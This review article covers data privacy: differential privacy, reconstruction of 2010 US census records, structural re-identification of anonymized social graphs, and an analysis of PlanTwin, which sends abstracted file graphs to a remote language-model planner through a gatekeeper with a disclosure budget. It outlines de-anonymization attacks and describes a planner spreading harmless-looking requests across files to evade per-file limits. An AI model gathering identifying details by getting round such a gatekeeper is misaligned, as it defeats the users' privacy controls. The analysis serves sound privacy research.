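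### Differential privacy

Dwork's *Differential Privacy* (2006), which contains the first version of the impossibility proof, replaces Dalenius's standard with a relative one. The question is no longer what an attacker can learn about Okafor, but how much more the attacker can learn because Okafor's record is in the data. In Dwork and Naor's statement of the definition, a randomised procedure K is ε-differentially private if

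Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

for every pair of datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ by one record, and for every set S of possible outputs. A small ε means that adding or removing any one person hardly changes the probability of any result.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have diabetes. It first adds a random whole number to the count. The number is 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on, with the probability halving at each step.

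An attacker might know the diagnosis of every patient except Okafor. If 83 of the others have diabetes, the true count is 84 if Okafor has diabetes, and 83 if he doesn't or if he isn't in the data. The attacker could tell which from an exact count, but sees only the noisy one. The chance that the noisy count is 84 is 1/3 if he has diabetes and 1/6 if he does not, a ratio of two. A more extreme count doesn't help the attacker any more than this. The chance of a count of 90 is 1/192 in the first case and 1/384 in the second, again a ratio of two. Here e^ε = 2, so ε is about 0.69. An attacker who initially thought there was a 10% chance that Okafor had diabetes would raise that to 18% at most. The published count would be off by 1.3 on average, which is small for a count of about 84.

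This attacker already knew everything in the data except one diagnosis, yet the release could at most double the odds. Differential privacy guarantees this limit whatever side information an attacker has. Outside knowledge affects what the attacker believes beforehand, but it doesn't increase the effect of one record on the release. The hospital doesn't have to choose quasi-identifiers or guess who might have a voter list, because the inequality holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including the pair that the best-informed attacker is trying to tell apart.

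The guarantee also holds across repeated releases, though it becomes weaker. If the hospital publishes two such counts, with fresh noise in each, their ε values add up and the odds can change by a factor of four. The same arithmetic applies to groups, so for a family of five the factor is 2⁵ = 32. Dwork and Naor point out that protection has to weaken as groups grow, since the purpose of statistics is to reveal things about large groups. (It is much less obvious how to apply the definition to a graph of one private environment, where the entire dataset needs protection.) The choice of ε also matters a great deal, because with ε = 10 the permitted factor is about 22,000, which would protect hardly anybody.

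Differential privacy does not stop people from drawing conclusions about a person from general facts. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of the 20,463 residents described themselves as White in the 2020 census. Anyone who knows that a woman lives there can guess that she is White and will very probably be right. The guess would be just as good if she had never filled in the form, so it doesn't count as a breach of her privacy. Differential privacy also doesn't protect Terry Gross's height from someone who knows how it compares with the average height of Lithuanian women, because that average would be nearly the same with or without any one woman's record.

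### Recovering records from totals

Statistics offices have long treated tables of totals as safer than individual records. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, an open letter with several co-signatories, gives a small example of how totals can fail. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To hide the size of each business, the statistics office only publishes totals that cover two businesses at a time. Suppose the figures are:

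| Businesses in the total | Employees |
|---|---|
| Both in North Bend | 17 |
| Both in South Bend | 28 |
| Both breweries | 32 |
| Both bottling companies | 13 |
| Both publicly owned businesses (North Bend's brewery, South Bend's bottler) | 20 |

Adding the employee totals for breweries and publicly owned businesses, then subtracting the total for South Bend, gives 32 + 20 − 28 = 24. This counts North Bend's brewery twice and the other businesses cancel out, so the brewery has 12 employees. Subtraction then gives the employee counts for the other three businesses. The attacker only had to know which businesses were in each total.

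Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003 that this can happen to almost any dataset if the office answers enough questions, even when it adds some error to the answers. In their model, each of n people has a secret bit, 0 or 1. The attacker can name any group of people and ask how many of them have a 1, and each answer is wrong by at most E.

If the attacker gets an answer for every possible group and finds a list of bits whose count for each group is within E of the answer, that list is wrong about at most 4E people. One of those groups is everyone whose bit is really 0 but is 1 on the list. Its true count is 0, and its count on the list is the number of people in it. Both counts are within E of the published answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same argument covers everyone whose bit is really 1 but is 0 on the list. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, the attacker gets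 at least 960 right.

No office could answer a question about every group, since 1,000 people form more groups than there are atoms in the universe. But Dinur and Nissim also proved that a manageable number of randomly chosen groups is enough to recover nearly all the bits if the errors are much smaller than the square root of n (about 32 for 1,000 people). An office can prevent this by adding larger errors or answering fewer questions.

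The attacker in this model knows exactly who is in each group, which may be unrealistic. According to *Anonymization*, a review of the field, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues later extended the attack to ordinary cross-tabulations and regression results. But their attacker already has everyone's complete record except for one sensitive attribute, which the review calls an important limitation in practice. The reviewers knew of only one successful attack of this kind on real published tables, which the US Census Bureau carried out on its own data.

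### The attack on the 2010 census

The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them for single census blocks, which can have as few as one resident. To protect privacy, it moved some households to other blocks in the data, a method called swapping, and otherwise relied on aggregation. It was much stricter about individual records, releasing only a 10% sample and identifying no area with fewer than 100,000 people.

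Abowd and colleagues, most of whom worked for the Bureau, tried to rebuild the individual records from 34 of the 180 sets of tables. Some blocks were easy. For example, one table showed that the only resident of a block in Yankton, South Dakota, was White, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic. For larger blocks, they treated each published count as an equation and used standard optimisation software to find a list of residents that satisfied all the equations.

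Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that practically infinitely many lists could satisfy the equations, each attaching different identities to the records. Abowd and colleagues responded by calculating how far any two solutions for a block could differ. With ages grouped into 38 bands, there was only one solution in 70% of inhabited blocks, which had 97 million residents. Across the country, no more than 20.1% of records could differ, and only in race and ethnicity. Muralidhar's objection therefore fails for those 97 million people and has limited force for the rest. An attacker could also do this calculation from published data alone and so find out which records were certain.

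The attacker would be certain only of the swapped file, which differed slightly from people's original answers. The reconstruction agreed with those answers for 91.9% of people when ages were grouped into bands, but for only 46.6% when exact ages were used.

The reconstructed records had no names, so the researchers added them by matching block, sex and age to data that the Bureau had bought from four commercial companies around 2010. Of the 166 million matches, 68 million (41%) were correct in every detail, including race and ethnicity. Only 37% of the commercial records agreed with the census on person, block, sex and age band, so the researchers also simulated an attacker whose list of names, blocks, sexes and ages came from the census itself. That attacker made 268 million matches, of which 78% were correct.

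### How much of it was chance

Before those final results came out, the Bureau had reported that 46.48% of its reconstructed records matched a real person on block, exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, asked how many would have matched by chance. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people drawn at random from the national distribution of age and sex, then searched those blocks for randomly chosen combinations of age and sex and found a match 52.6% of the time. Guessing that everyone has the most common race and ethnicity on their block is right for 77.8% of people, so about 40.9% of random guesses should match on all five characteristics, which is not far below the Bureau's 46.48%.

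They also noticed that the Bureau's match rate was higher in large blocks than in small ones. Real reconstruction should be easier in small blocks, whereas a lucky guess is more likely to match someone in a block with more people.

Abowd and colleagues reply that this simulation allowed many guesses to match the same resident. If a block has one woman of 34, five guesses of "woman, 34" would all have counted as successes, while the Bureau's method let each resident match only once. This is a fair criticism of the 52.6% figure. But in their own comparison, which allowed one match per resident, simple guessing still did about as well as the attack. The table below gives the precision of each method. Both guessers take everyone's sex and age band from the published tables and guess only race and ethnicity. The last two columns cover people who differ from most of their neighbours in race or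 ethnicity, are the only person on their block with their sex and age band, and live on a block with only one possible reconstruction.

| Source of race and ethnicity | Everyone, commercial data | Everyone, census-quality data | People unlike their neighbours, commercial data | People unlike their neighbours, census-quality data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
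| Most common on the block | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Random guess in proportion to the block | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% | 20.2% |

For the population as a whole, then, Ruggles and Van Riper were right. With the commercial data, an attacker would have done better to guess everybody's race from the block than to use the reconstruction. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, argues that such guessing isn't an attack, because the census is supposed to tell people the racial make-up of a block. Abowd and colleagues agree, which is why they consider the last two columns more important. Nobody could work out from the neighbours that a particular resident differs from them, and the tables would have contained no sign of that difference if the resident had not answered the census. With census-quality data, this group had 3.4 million people,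 of whom the attack matched 2.4 million and was right about 2.3 million.

The 95.4% for commercial data covers only people whom the data placed on the correct block, and an outside attacker in 2010 would not have known which people those were. Many of the names would have belonged to people who had moved away or whose details were wrong. The attack is much more convincing when the attacker has an accurate list of names, addresses and birth dates, as a government agency or a large company might.

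Researchers also disagree about whether these attacks matter. Ruggles and Van Riper consider the census answers not very sensitive, and doubt that anyone would go to so much trouble to get them. In *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, Ruggles and Diana Magnuson add that there is no documented case of an outsider revealing an identified person's answers from decennial census data. Abowd and colleagues say they used race only as an illustration. They suggest that similar attacks could reveal that a couple is in a same-sex marriage, that a child is adopted or that more people live in a flat than the lease allows. They did not try to reconstruct households, so this remains untested.

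For the 2020 census, the Bureau switched to a system based on differential privacy. When Abowd and colleagues applied that system to the 2010 data and repeated the attack, precision for people unlike their neighbours fell from 95% to about 22%, roughly what the proportional guesser achieves. Swapping half of all households lowered precision only to 76–78% and did more damage to the statistics. Leaving out risky numbers under the 1980 census rules would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level tables that states need to draw voting districts.

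The Census Bureau can no longer use that system for new statistics. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) barred the Bureau from adding random noise to any statistical product. The order makes coarsening the preferred method and allows suppression (withholding numbers) as a last resort. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) confirms that the ban also covers swapping, and says the change responds to concerns that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy.

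Dwork and her co-signatories wrote the brewery example to protest this order. They expect the order to make statistics less useful, weaken protection, or both. The Bureau acknowledges that coarsening and suppression can reduce the detail available for small areas and small groups. It plans to release demonstration data for the 2030 census in mid-2027, and outsiders will then be able to try the same kind of reconstruction on that data.

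## Re-identification from the shape of a graph

An abstracted environment description consists of coarse labels and connections. Most of the evidence on how much the connections alone reveal comes from social networks. Companies and researchers often share graphs of who calls, emails or befriends whom, with random numbers in place of names. The nodes usually have no other labels, so an attacker has only the pattern of links to work with.

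### Seven employees

Suppose a small company releases a graph of which of its employees email one another, with letters in place of names:

| Node | Linked to | Number of links | Its neighbours' numbers of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 | 4 |
| B | A, C, D, E | 4 | 1, 1, 3, 4 |
| C | B | 1 | 4 |
| D | B, E, F, G | 4 | 2, 3, 3, 4 |
| E | B, D, G | 3 | 3, 4, 4 |
| F | D, G | 2 | 3, 4 |
| G | D, E, F | 3 | 2, 3, 4 |

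A node's degree is the number of links it has. An attacker who wants to find an employee called Priya starts with seven candidates. If the attacker knows that Priya emails four colleagues, her node must have degree four, which leaves only B and D. If the attacker also knows that two of those four colleagues email nobody else, Priya must be B.

In *Resisting Structural Re-identification in Anonymized Social Networks*, Hay, Miklau and colleagues measured the risk to real networks by sorting nodes into equivalence classes, first by degree, then by their neighbours' degrees, and so on outwards. In the example graph, degree gives the classes {A, C}, {B, D}, {E, G} and {F}, and the neighbours' degrees separate B from D and E from G. No knowledge of the links can separate A from C, because swapping them would leave the graph unchanged. But both email only B, so an attacker looking for either one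 still learns who their only contact is.

The table shows how many nodes were alone in their class in some of the networks that Hay and colleagues examined:

| Network | Nodes | Unique by degree | Unique by neighbours' degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails of managers at Enron | 111 | 2.7% | 73.9% |
| Physicists who wrote papers together | 2,510 | 0.2% | 40.4% |
| Web traffic of a university department | 4,213 | 0.5% | 11.1% |
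| Model of an internet provider's network | 939 | 0.9% | 5.9% |
| Artificial tree with three branches at each fork | 3,280 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The internet provider's network was fairly safe because many of its nodes were like A and C, with a single link to the same hub. A folder full of similar files would probably be safe for the same reason.

Hay and colleagues also proved that if the average degree of a random graph stays the same as the graph grows, every node eventually has a great many lookalikes. If the average degree instead grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes, and is large enough to keep the graph connected, the neighbours' degrees identify practically every node, however large the graph is. Most social networks seem to be sparse, which would make the largest ones safer than the small ones in the table.

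The percentages assume that the attacker knows the exact degree of each of the target's contacts. A colleague could plausibly know this, since people in organisations tend to know roughly whom their contacts deal with. In earlier work, Hay and colleagues found that attackers who knew only part of a target's neighbourhood generally did worse.

### Planting a pattern

An attacker can also prepare the graph before its release. Backstrom, Dwork and Kleinberg (2007), in *Wherefore Art Thou R3579X?*, describe such an active attack on a social network. The attacker opens a few fake accounts, links them in a chain, and tosses a coin to decide whether to link each remaining pair. The attacker then befriends each target from a different combination of these accounts.

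When the operator releases the graph, the attacker looks for the fake accounts in it. The search starts at every node with the same degree as the first account, moves to any neighbour that has the second account's degree and the right links to the nodes already on the path, and continues along the chain. If only one path reaches the end, its nodes must be the fake accounts. The attacker can then recognise each target by its combination of links to the fake accounts, and see which targets are linked to one another.

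Backstrom and colleagues tested this on LiveJournal, a blogging site with 4.4 million users in its main network. Seven fake accounts were usually enough, and they exposed about 70 targets on average, or 2,415 pairs of people. The attack depended on the accounts' degrees because the links among the accounts would not have been unique on their own. Every seven-node pattern that contains such a chain already existed somewhere in LiveJournal.

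In the passive version of the attack, ordinary users look for themselves in the released graph. Backstrom and colleagues found that three or four friends could often find themselves by pooling their contact lists. The friends could then identify only those contacts who had a unique combination of links to the group, and even a group of six usually identified few people. A group could identify many more by adding links to chosen targets before the release.

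It is unclear how easily an operator would notice the fake accounts. Backstrom and colleagues thought that seven ordinary-looking accounts would be hard to spot. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009), in *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, replied that real users have little reason to link back to strangers. They searched a LiveJournal graph of who had linked to whom and found no group of seven accounts joined in a chain without links from outside the group, so a planted group that nobody linked back to would stand out.

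### Spreading out from a few known people

Narayanan and Shmatikov, who had earlier attacked the Netflix data, wanted to identify people on a much larger scale without planting anything. Their attacker has a second graph, with names, that covers some of the same people. The attacker also needs a few people already identified in both graphs, called seeds.

Suppose the attacker has a graph of the seven employees' friendships, and these happen to follow the same pattern as their emails. The attacker already knows that Tom is D and Wei is F. Lucy is the only person who is friends with both Tom and Wei, and G is the only node linked to both D and F, so Lucy is G. Omar is the only other friend that Tom and Lucy share, so he is E. Priya is friends with Tom and Omar, so she is B. The attack stops there because A and C look the same.

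Real graphs agree much less than this. Narayanan and Shmatikov tried to identify the users of an anonymous Twitter graph from a named graph of Flickr, a photo-sharing site. For people who used both, the two graphs had less than 15% of their relationships in common. The algorithm therefore repeats these steps:

1. It takes an unmatched person in one graph and scores every unmatched person in the other by how many of their neighbours it has already matched to each other. It adjusts the scores so that people with many links don't win too easily.
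2. It accepts the best candidate only if the score is clearly ahead of the second best, as in the Netflix attack.
3. It repeats the comparison with the graphs swapped, and drops the match if the answer is different.
4. It uses the new match as evidence for further ones, and goes back over earlier matches, since it makes most of its mistakes near the start.

To check the results, the researchers found about 27,000 people whose usernames or real names matched on the two sites. Starting from 150 seeds, the algorithm identified 30.8% of these people correctly and 12.1% wrongly, and named nobody for the other 57%. These figures give more weight to people with more links. About 28% of the identifications the algorithm made were wrong, so its precision was about 72% and its recall about 31%. The 12% error rate that Narayanan and Shmatikov report is a share of all the targets, including those for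 whom the algorithm named nobody. In 41% of the errors, the algorithm picked someone directly linked to the right person.

The attack needs enough seeds to work. In tests on parts of a social network with over 100,000 people each, it either identified a large share of the people or stopped after identifying at most a few dozen. Most of the shift from failure to success came between 15 and 45 seeds, though the number needed depends heavily on the graph.

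A named copy of an anonymous graph can help identify its nodes. *Link Prediction by De-anonymization* (2011) describes how a team won a contest to predict links in an anonymous graph taken from Flickr. The team used seeds and propagation to identify the nodes.

A later attack used a trained classifier to judge whether two nodes represented the same person. According to *An Automated Social Graph De-anonymization Technique* (2014), it needed no minimum number of seeds, and with ten seeds it recognised 16.74% of true pairs while wrongly accepting 1% of false ones. But each graph had about 50,000 nodes, so if the 1% rate held for every possible pair, each person would have about 500 false matches. The classifier would then be better at narrowing down candidates than at identifying people.

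### How much two graphs must overlap

In *On the Privacy of Anonymized Networks*, Pedarsani and Grossglauser (2011) asked when an attacker with unlimited computing power could match two graphs without seeds. They assumed a true network of n people in which every pair is equally likely to be linked. The attacker has two incomplete copies of this network, one with names, and each copy includes any true link with probability s. The attacker tries every way of pairing the nodes and picks the one that leaves the fewest links without a counterpart in the other copy.

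They proved that in a very large, sparse network this almost certainly identifies everyone correctly if the average degree in each copy is slightly more than

8 × (2 − s)/s² × ln n

For a million people, the requirement is about 110 links each if the copies are identical. It rises to about 660 if each copy has half of the true links, so that a third of the links seen in either copy appear in both. The requirement grows slowly with the size of the network but steeply as the overlap shrinks.

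If the average degree is below ln n, which is about 14 for a million people, some people will have no links, and no method can tell them apart. *Settling the Sharp Reconstruction Thresholds of Random Graph Matching* (2021) later located the exact boundary for a perfect match. It also proved that dense random graphs have a sharp threshold, above which nearly every node can be matched and below which almost none can. Sparser graphs have no such jump, so an attacker may be able to match only some of the nodes.

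The Twitter graph had an average degree of about 38, far too low for Pedarsani and Grossglauser's guarantee to apply. Narayanan and Shmatikov still identified almost a third of their targets, because they had seeds and did not need to match everyone. Real networks also have more structure than random ones, and Pedarsani and Grossglauser expect, but did not prove, that this makes them easier to match.

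### The same person months later

An attacker's named data may also come from a different time than the de-identified records. Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, studied the phone records of 43,606 people over 35 weeks. Each person had a small graph of their calls and texts, with fresh pseudonyms in every graph so that nobody could join the graphs by matching pseudonyms. Given one week of a known person's graph, the attacker had to find that person among everyone's graphs from an earlier period.

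The researchers trained a neural network to turn each weekly graph into a list of numbers, so that graphs of the same person gave similar lists. The attacker then picked the person whose list was closest to the target's. Using only the target's direct contacts, the attacker was right 15% of the time. Adding the contacts' own calls and texts raised this to 52%, falling to 24% when the data were 20 weeks apart. In Bluetooth records of who had been near whom, covering just over 500 people, direct contacts alone identified the target 26% of the time.

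The network used behaviour, such as the timing and length of calls, as well as structure, so these numbers do not measure structure alone. The target was also always among the candidates, and the attacker already had a named sample of the same kind of data. But the results suggest changing the node numbers in every session may not stop a server from recognising the same environment.

### Making the nodes look alike

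The simplest defence extends k-anonymity to graphs. Liu and Terzi's k-degree anonymity requires every node to share its degree with at least k − 1 others. The company could meet this requirement for k = 2 by adding a false link between E and F. A and C would then have one link each, F and G three, and B, D and E four. But among the people with four links, Priya would still be the only one with two contacts who email nobody else.

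Zhou and Pei went further and added links until each node's immediate neighbourhood matched at least k − 1 others. According to Narayanan and Shmatikov, this took 6% more links in a test network with an average degree of four, and the increase would probably be much larger in a denser one. Narayanan and Shmatikov did not test either defence, but they object that an attacker with a second network knows about far more than one neighbourhood. They also point out that an operator could satisfy such definitions by publishing k copies of the entire graph, without protecting anyone.

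They did test random changes to the links. With 50 seeds, more noise reduced the share of people identified, but the algorithm still identified people on a large scale. *How to Quantify Graph De-anonymization Risks* similarly concludes that one method of publishing a graph with differential privacy is ineffective against structural attacks at settings that leave the graph useful.

Hay and colleagues proposed merging nodes into groups and publishing a summary of the groups and their connections. This hides individual nodes but still lets researchers estimate many properties of the network. It would be less suitable for a software agent, because the agent's remote planner must be able to refer to a particular file.

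### Language models and labelled graphs

There seems to be no published experiment in which a language model matches two graphs, or identifies the nodes of one, from structure alone. The recent attacks by Lermen et al. and Ko et al. used text, search histories and film ratings. Two other recent studies involved graphs with labelled links but no attempt to identify anyone.

*Privacy-protected Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (Ning, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets a remote model answer questions from a private knowledge graph, which stores facts as labelled links between things. The system replaces the things' names with meaningless codes but keeps the labels on the links. A language model then infers what kind of thing each code stands for. For example, if something has a population, a time zone and a larger place that contains it,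 the model can label it "geographic location". The system relies on this attribute inference to find the right facts.

A rare combination of labelled links could reveal what a graph describes, particularly if it is something well known. Ning and colleagues may therefore be too optimistic in assuming that the link labels carry little privacy risk because they describe the graph's layout rather than its contents.

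In *Link Inference Attack on Privacy-Preserving Knowledge Graphs*, Bouguerra, Harrouche and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could recover links that the owner had deleted. They used a public graph whose 14,541 nodes were people, films and other things, with codes in place of names. In one test, they left the genres of about 70% of the films visible and hid the rest. The attacker trained an ordinary classifier on the visible genres, using features such as how many links each node had and how many neighbours two nodes shared. The classifier's first guess was right for 74% of the films with hidden genres.

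Some of that success may have come from guessing popular genres, since the attack was compared with random guessing. The attack also got 46% right for links between award nominees, but failed completely on a rare relation with only three test cases. Deleting a sensitive link is therefore a weak defence when an attacker can see many similar links. An attacker who had only the graph of one private environment would lack those examples, although a language model might have learned similar patterns in training.

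### What a private environment has in common with a social network

To identify people in a graph, these attackers needed a second source of names that overlapped with it. Narayanan and Shmatikov used Flickr, Creţu and colleagues used another week of the target's calls, and Backstrom and colleagues planted their own accounts in the graph. A company's private files rarely have a public counterpart unless they closely follow an open-source project. Even then, recognising the project would not show which of its many users the environment belongs to.

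Labels make an environment graph more distinctive. If A were a settings file and C a test file, an attacker could tell them apart immediately. Link types and directions help in the same way, and Pedarsani and Grossglauser note that such extra information can only benefit the attacker.

An environment graph is small, which makes individual nodes easier to single out, as with the Enron managers. Someone who already has a list of the files may therefore be able to work out which node is which. But a small graph also provides less evidence for identifying the environment as a whole. Pedarsani and Grossglauser's formula implies that even two identical unlabelled graphs of 300 nodes would need about 46 links per node to guarantee a perfect match. The proof applies only to very large graphs, so the figure is a rough guide, but few files in a software project are likely to have that many dependencies.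 An attacker would have to rely heavily on the labels, and would still need a named graph to compare them with.

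## The matching experiment on abstracted work environments

Narayanan and Shmatikov could name anonymous Twitter users because they had a graph from Flickr with names on it. Yu and colleagues gave their attacker a similar advantage when they tested PlanTwin, the system that sends a remote planner an abstract graph in place of a developer's files. The attacker had descriptions of 15 known files and had to work out which file a node represented. A simple matching rule chose the correct file 94% of the time. No other published experiment seems to have tried to match descriptions of this kind to real files.

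### How a file becomes a node

PlanTwin's local program puts each file through four stages. The sample file in the paper is a requirements document, which would go through them like this:

1. Extraction sorts the file into one of six kinds (code, document, log, structured record, settings or a container for secrets). It also assigns a narrower class, here "requirements specification", and adds tags for what the file contains and what the planner could use it for. By default this stage follows fixed rules, such as checking the file extension, but a small language model on the user's machine can do the job instead.
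2. Redaction removes names, email addresses, file paths, passwords, access keys and similar details, which it finds with search patterns and keywords.
3. Generalisation replaces exact sizes and dates with coarse labels, and a count becomes "one", "few" or "many".
4. The last stage fits whatever is left into a fixed form that has no space for free text.

The planner then receives a node called "artifact 17". The node describes a medium-sized document of restricted sensitivity that changed recently and contains tables, dates and constraints. It also marks the document as suitable for comparing with other files or extracting constraints from. Edges show how files are related, for instance that one depends on, derives from, resembles or conflicts with another.

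The planner cannot open the document. It can only request one of eight operations, and a local program called the gatekeeper allows or refuses each request. If the planner requests a comparison of two files, the result shows which fields differ but not their contents.

Each result still reveals a little more about the files to the planner. Yu and colleagues tried splitting the comparison into two narrower operations in a small pilot with five tasks per version. Plan quality rose by 0.6 percentage points, but the planner used 12 percentage points more of its disclosure budget, PlanTwin's limit on how much it reveals to the planner.

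### The disclosure budget

The gatekeeper keeps a running total for each file. Every field has a cost, which the gatekeeper adds to the total the first time it releases that field. If a release would take the total over the file's limit, the gatekeeper withholds the field. The sample document would cost 8 in all:

| Field | Cost | Sample document | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 0.5 | Document | 0.5 |
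| Class | 2 | Requirements specification | 2 |
| Sensitivity | 1 | Restricted | 1 |
| Date of last change | 0.5 | Recent | 0.5 |
| Content tags | 1 each | Tables, dates, constraints | 3 |
| Use tags | 0.5 each | Compare, extract constraints | 1 |
| Edges | 3 each | None shown | 0 |
| Total | | | 8 |

Size has no listed cost. A single edge to another file would bring the total to 11.

No one can say how much of this the gatekeeper would release, because Yu and colleagues give no numbers for the limits in either their March 2026 preprint or the revised version they later published with the IEEE, an engineering society. They say only that the limit can vary with the type of object and its sensitivity. The gatekeeper releases just the kind at first and adds other fields when an operation needs them.

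### Plan quality and leaked strings

To find out whether a planner could still do its job, Yu and colleagues wrote 60 artificial tasks covering ten kinds of work, from code review to database administration. They scored each plan by comparing the operations in it with the operations they expected. If a task calls for an audit, a comparison and a summary, and the plan has an audit, a comparison and something irrelevant, then two of its three operations are right and it has two of the three it needed, for a score of 0.67. The average scores were:

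| Planner | Full contents | Contents after redaction | PlanTwin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.843 | 0.887 | 0.808 |
| GLM 5 | 0.834 | 0.855 | 0.810 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.802 | 0.788 | 0.792 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.832 | 0.861 | 0.689 |

Three of the four planners did nearly as well with the abstract graph as with the files. The best planner that ran entirely on the user's machine scored only 0.578, so sending the graph to a remote model is clearly useful. Small differences in the table probably mean little, since three planners scored higher with redacted files than with complete ones. The scores also measure only whether the planner chose the right operations, not whether the work turned out well.

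PlanTwin also got a perfect score for non-disclosure, which is the share of secrets planted in the tasks, such as passwords, email addresses and internal server names, that did not appear in what the planner received. Ordinary redaction scored 83.5% overall but only 12% on coding tasks, where it missed most of the passwords and keys written into the code.

The perfect score follows from the design, because the form has no field that could hold a password. It stayed at 100% even when Yu and colleagues switched off the redaction stage. But the score measures whether secret strings leaked, not whether anyone could identify the files. A description that fitted only one file would also score 100%. The insurance record that Sweeney traced to Governor Weld would too, if the test had searched only for his name and address.

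Yu and colleagues also varied the budget. Cutting all the limits to a quarter lowered plan quality from 0.80 to 0.51, while cutting them to three quarters did no harm. In another test, they let the running totals build up over 58 consecutive tasks. By the end, the planner had used up the budget in all ten kinds of work, so after a long working session a planner may have received as much information about the files as the limits allow. The gatekeeper had also blocked eight files completely. Average plan quality hardly changed (0.767 against 0.773), although for coding it dropped from 0.75 to 0.52.

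### Fifteen candidate files

In the matching test there were no limits. Each of 500 trials used a pool of 15 files, drawn from a library of templates for code, settings, documentation and infrastructure files. Five of the 15 served as targets. For each target, the attacker saw its description and picked the candidate that agreed with it on the most fields. Yu and colleagues gave the attacker different numbers of fields to compare, then repeated the test with smaller and larger pools:

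| Fields compared | Cost of releasing them | 5 candidates | 15 candidates | 30 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random guess) | 0 | 19.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Kind | 0.5 | 63.1% | 33.5% | 19.7% |
| Kind and class | 2.5 | 94.1% | 78.6% | 63.3% |
| Kind, class, content tags and sensitivity | 6.5 for the sample document | 98.9% | 94.1% | 88.3% |

The attacker's descriptions of the candidates seem to come from the same software as the target's description. If so, the right file always matches perfectly, and the attacker can go wrong only when another candidate has an identical description and it has to guess between them. The expected success rate is then the number of different descriptions divided by the number of files. For example, suppose a pool has five files, two of them code files and the other three each of a different kind. An attacker who compares only kinds will always identify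 the other three and will be right half the time about the code files. With four kinds among five files, it succeeds four times out of five on average.

The reported results fit this well. With 30 candidates, 19.7% corresponds to 5.9 different kinds, close to the six in PlanTwin. With 15 candidates, 94.1% means a typical pool had about 14 different descriptions.

The test therefore measures how varied the template library is, much as Hay and colleagues measured how many nodes in a network were alone in their equivalence class. An attacker with the same fields could do better only if it knew something else about the target. But the result could be very different for a real project. If a folder has 200 test files with the same labels, the attacker can only guess among them, whereas a small project with one file of each class would offer no protection.

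A field's cost is a poor guide to how much the field helps the attacker. The kind has a cost of only 0.5, yet it makes the attacker five times as likely to succeed in a pool of 15. Kind and class have a combined cost of 2.5, and with both the attacker succeeds 78.6% of the time. For the sample document, including the content tags and sensitivity would raise the total cost by 4, but in the test they raised the success rate by only 15.5 percentage points.

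A planner also needs the class for much of its work, because it can't compare the authentication module with the payment module without knowing which is which. Any limit that allows such a task probably lets the attacker reach 78.6% in a pool like this one.

Even the attacker with the most information ignored the graph's date, use tags and edges, although Yu and colleagues call its method a "full fingerprint". Yu and colleagues assign edges the highest cost because they consider them highly identifying, and Hay and colleagues' results suggest that this is correct. Using the edges could only have helped the attacker.

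### What the test leaves open

Yu and colleagues reasonably conclude that PlanTwin needs its disclosure budget, but neither version of the paper reports a success rate with the budget switched on. The test shows that files are easy to match when PlanTwin releases these fields without limit, but not how much the limits help.

The attacker also had a list of candidates with their descriptions, which a remote planner would not normally have. A former employee might know the files well enough to write such a list. If the project closely follows some open-source software, anyone could produce one by running PlanTwin's extraction on the public code. Without a list, a language model would have to rely on what it knows about software projects in general or remembers about this one. Yu and colleagues did not test a language model as an attacker, so the 94% is weak evidence of how well one would do.

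The targets were single files, and the right answer was always in the pool. To find out which company a project belongs to, an attacker would have to look at the whole graph, and the budget sets no limit on what is released about the graph as a whole. Each file has its own limit, and Yu and colleagues measure the total disclosure by whichever file has revealed the most. If a project has 300 files and the gatekeeper releases the kind and class of each, every file has a modest total of 2.5, but the planner has a fairly detailed inventory of the project.

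### The revised version

In the IEEE version, Yu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They describe a planner that spreads harmless-looking requests over many files, stays below the limit for each one and still collects identifying details. They call their defence against it "bounded rather than complete".

The new version is more careful elsewhere too. The preprint's abstract says that the full pipeline reduces plan quality by less than 2.2%, but this figure comes from comparing PlanTwin with versions of itself that skip some of the stages. The new abstract instead gives Kimi K2.5's loss compared with sending the full contents, which is about 4%. It also says that some identifiability remains, and a footnote says that PlanTwin "does not provide architectural anonymity".

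Yu and colleagues now leave much of the protection to whoever installs the system. They recommend using it where there are many similar files, choosing common classes over rare ones, and keeping the list of content tags short. A combination of tags can be risky even if each tag is common. They give the example of a file that contains a cryptographic key, a regulatory identifier and a marker for a development environment.

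The IEEE version also excludes attackers who already know a great deal about the target population, beyond what the matching test covers. This may leave out the most relevant attacker, because a model trained on much of the world's public code could have learned a lot about the projects it is shown. The preprint described a possible extension in which the planner would work on a mock-up of the project, and warned that the privacy argument for this extension would fail if the model had memorised the codebase in training. The IEEE version still requires the planner to have no such outside knowledge, but no longer mentions memorisation.

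Two new experiments showed less about identifiability than they could have. In one, Yu and colleagues changed the relative costs of the fields and adjusted the limits to match. Plan quality fell by 8 to 15 points. Because the non-disclosure score was still 100%, they concluded that privacy was unaffected. But that score would be 100% with any costs, and they did not repeat the matching test.
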